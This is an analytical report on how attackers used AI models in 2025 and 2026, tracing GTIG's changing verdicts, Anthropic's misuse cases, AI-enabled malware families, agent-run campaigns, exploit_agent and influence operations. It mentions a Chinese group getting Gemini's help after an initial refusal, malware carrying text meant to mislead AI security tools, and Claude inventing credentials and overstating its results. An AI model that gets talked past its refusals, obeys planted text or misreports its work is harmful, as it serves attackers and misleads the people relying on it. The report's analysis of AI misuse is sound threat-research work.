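The best evidence against a dramatic change among ordinary criminals comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with routine coding. Beginners got little from it because they could already buy or copy ready-made attack tools, and many valued learning from other hackers. AI had a larger effect on activities that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts. They call this a "scaling" of existing cybercrime "rather than a rupture". They did not study states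 or serious organised crime.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and described individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked at a whole community, so a few attackers may have gained a great deal while most gained little.

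One of Anthropic's cases shows how speed alone can matter. Attackers have long rewritten their malware after security companies learned to detect it, and the time this took gave defenders some relief. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to keep rebuilding it until it went undetected. If attackers can do this faster than defenders can respond, detection no longer slows them down. Speed also matters for published software flaws. The NCSC noted that attackers already began exploiting some of them within days, and an attacker who exploits a flaw before any victim has installed the update gets much of the benefit of a zero-day.

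It therefore seems reasonable to treat a productivity gain as a new capability once it makes an unprofitable attack profitable or lets attackers act faster than a defence can respond. GTIG's study could not check for this because it did not measure how much time or money Gemini saved.

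## November 2025 to November 2026: how Google's verdict changed

GTIG updated its January 2025 study five times between November 2025 and November 2026. It widened its evidence beyond chatbot prompts to include malware, investigations of break-ins and an attacker's server. The verdict therefore changed partly because attackers did new things and partly because GTIG examined more kinds of evidence.

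### November 2025: malware that queries a language model

On 5 November 2025, GTIG wrote in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". They were also deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five families of malware:

| Malware | What it does | What AI adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and information about the computer | A model writes the commands it runs | Used in operations |
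| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access credentials | AI tools already on the victim's machine search for more secrets | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Nothing while it runs, but it contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself and tries to spread to other drives | Gemini rewrites its code to avoid detection | Experimental |
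| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files | A model writes scripts during the attack | Experimental |

In June 2025, GTIG identified APT28, a Russian government-backed group, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator while it queried Qwen, an open-weight model, for commands to collect system information and copy documents. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers.

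This technique was new in that it relied on AI. But a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware beforehand, and GTIG did not show that APT28 stole anything it could not have stolen without AI.

PROMPTFLUX was further from being a threat. Its developer had switched off the function that updates its code, and Google said the malware could not compromise a victim's device or network. Sandra Joyce described the overall change more cautiously than the report did, writing in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" the new malware.

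Google based the November update on "the broader threat landscape", not only on the Gemini web app. GTIG would probably have missed both PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX if it had repeated the January method. It sometimes reached its January verdict again when it looked at hackers' ordinary use of Gemini. For example, a suspected Chinese group asked for help with cloud systems it did not know well, and GTIG classed this as productivity.

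Some of the activity GTIG saw on Gemini had changed, though. In January every jailbreak it saw had failed, but now a Chinese group got Gemini's help exploiting a compromised system after an initial refusal. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, used Gemini for research while moving from public tools to its own malware, a move GTIG called "an evolution in the group's capability". The group also gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

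### February 2026: no "breakthrough capabilities"

GTIG sounded less alarmed three months later. In the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, it wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

This is consistent with the November verdict. Malware can use a technique nobody has tried before without changing the threat landscape, so "breakthrough" is a higher standard than "novel". The sentence also leaves out criminals.

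The main new malware was HONESTCUE, which GTIG had first seen in September 2025. It uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware, and it keeps that code in memory so that no file remains on the disk. GTIG suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing it.

Google also had better evidence of what hackers did after using Gemini. A group that GTIG calls UNC6418 used it to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. GTIG did not say whether the phishing succeeded.

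GTIG saw growing interest in AI agents among attackers, but no evidence that anyone had used them in real attacks. Anthropic had already reported cases from its own records. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making the main decisions.

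Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that other defenders could check. That is a fair complaint, though Anthropic did disclose that Claude sometimes invented login credentials and overstated its results, so the hackers had to check its output.

### May 2026: a zero-day exploit

On 11 May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that GTIG had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several prominent criminal hackers had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once.

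The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. An attacker with a valid username and password could use the flaw to skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. The developer had written in an exception that wrongly treated something as trusted. Conventional scanners look mainly for crashes and mishandled input, and would tend to miss a mistake like this because the program runs as written. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer apparently intended.

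Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. The exploit had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the criminals before they could use it.

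Other AI-assisted malware had reached real targets. Google linked two families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. AI had written harmless filler code for both to disguise what they did. PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered, is more unusual because it sends Gemini a description of what is on an Android phone's screen, then carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. GTIG reported no victims and found no apps containing it in Google's app store.

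APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published software flaws and check exploits for them. This looks like a productivity gain but may be more than that. GTIG said it gave the group a collection of exploits that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance".

A suspected Chinese group had also begun using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents chose between scanning tools and checked for flaws with little human oversight. GTIG did not report a break-in.

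### September 2026: a campaign in under six hours

The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, included a case in which AI agents ran much of an attack on real victims. A criminal seeking money had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run several agents. According to ITPro, a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions were enough for the attacker to plan, build and run a mass campaign to steal login credentials in less than six hours.

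CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026. It says GTIG based the edition's findings on Mandiant's break-in investigations, GTIG's own tracking of attackers, and activity that Google's defences detected.

The six-hour figure would be more informative with an estimate of how long the attacker would have needed without AI. ITPro says only that the campaign had the speed and scale usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups.

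GTIG did not consider this full automation. It said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

### November 2026: exploit_agent

That changed on 16 November, when GTIG described a system it called exploit_agent in the latest edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google announced the findings under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), on a page that also promoted its AI security product.

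When a vendor fixes a flaw, the difference between the old and new code can reveal how to attack computers without the update. The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. It works out what the vendor fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically, using both leading models and models running on the attacker's own machines.

GTIG found the system on an exposed server, alongside stolen data. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and that comments in the code were in Russian. GTIG did not name a group or a government. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The stolen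 data shows that the operator had victims, but not how much of the theft exploit_agent carried out by itself.

Press accounts differ on how much people were involved. Otto writes that there was no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that GTIG put the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

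Otto's summary goes further than GTIG did. In the passage Otto quotes, GTIG said attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an intrusion. A person also had to set the system up, since its configuration file includes instructions on where to enter access keys for the AI models. The server held separate scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server. Someone may have run those by hand. It therefore seems safest to say only that exploit_agent worked without human direction from patch to exploit.

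Other attackers automated less. An intruder in the US aerospace sector used CAIRN, an open-source system of several agents. Another attacker used a platform built on PentAGI, a similar tool, to scan organisations in Asia for flaws between late August and early October. Riley says these tools automate separate steps of an intrusion. They also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

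### Known flaws, zero-days and speed

According to Matthews, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said most attackers were going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", rather than using groundbreaking methods.

Although this could be read as a repeat of the January 2025 verdict, greater speed leaves defenders less time to install a fix. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations, according to Riley. In one case the attackers gained control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

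AI can also help attackers indirectly, by helping defenders find flaws that then become public. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that a security company's AI agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

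Attackers also exploited more zero-days. Otto reports that GTIG counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Otto does not report GTIG saying that AI caused the increase.

GTIG concluded in Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. But it attributed the year's rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", Greig reports. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August, already more than the 127 for all of 2025. GTIG thought attackers may have found it more efficient to use AI on patches than to search for unknown flaws.

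The zero-day count is a poor measure of AI's effect. Google counts only flaws that attackers exploited, whatever tools they used to find them. If Google stopped the criminals in the May case before they attacked anyone, their exploit would not count, even though it is GTIG's best evidence of AI helping to produce one. The figure of 22 also covers only a single month.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic judged uplift by speed, scale and depth, and argued that commentators focused too much on AI developing exploits. It thought the greater risk was that attackers could work faster and against more targets throughout an intrusion, with fewer resources. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse it described involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

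### Influence operations

GTIG's verdict on propaganda changed much less. In February 2026, Google reported that propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were using Gemini to research, translate and write, and to produce political satire and printed posters. It found no successful automation and no "breakthrough capabilities". It had not found this content in circulation, so it could not say how audiences responded.

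Google repeated the verdict in May, although propagandists seemed to be getting better at building their own tools. The most striking example did not involve Gemini. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload added false messages to real news videos, probably using an AI copy of the journalist's voice. The campaign had long faked videos from well-known media organisations, so GTIG saw this as an improvement to an established tactic.

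By November, some operators had moved from writing posts to building systems to distribute them. Riley reports that a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through banks of remotely controlled phones. That is about a thousand times as many accounts as the influence service that Anthropic had described in April 2025. But the figure is the contractor's target, not a count of working accounts, and it doesn't measure whether real people would pay attention. The operators of another platform, which targeted political opinion in Europe and the Middle East, asked for camera flaws in generated photos to make them look like smartphone pictures.

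In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report of 8 October 2026, OpenAI says it disrupted a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. The Iranian operation planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Propagandists did all of this before language models existed, and AI mainly reduces the work.

An incident before the US midterm elections in November 2026 is harder to classify as a productivity gain. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and formerly directed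 the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than a social media post can. Propagandists with few followers could also use chatbots to reach people who ask them about the news. However, this is a single incident, and it does not show that the video changed anyone's vote.
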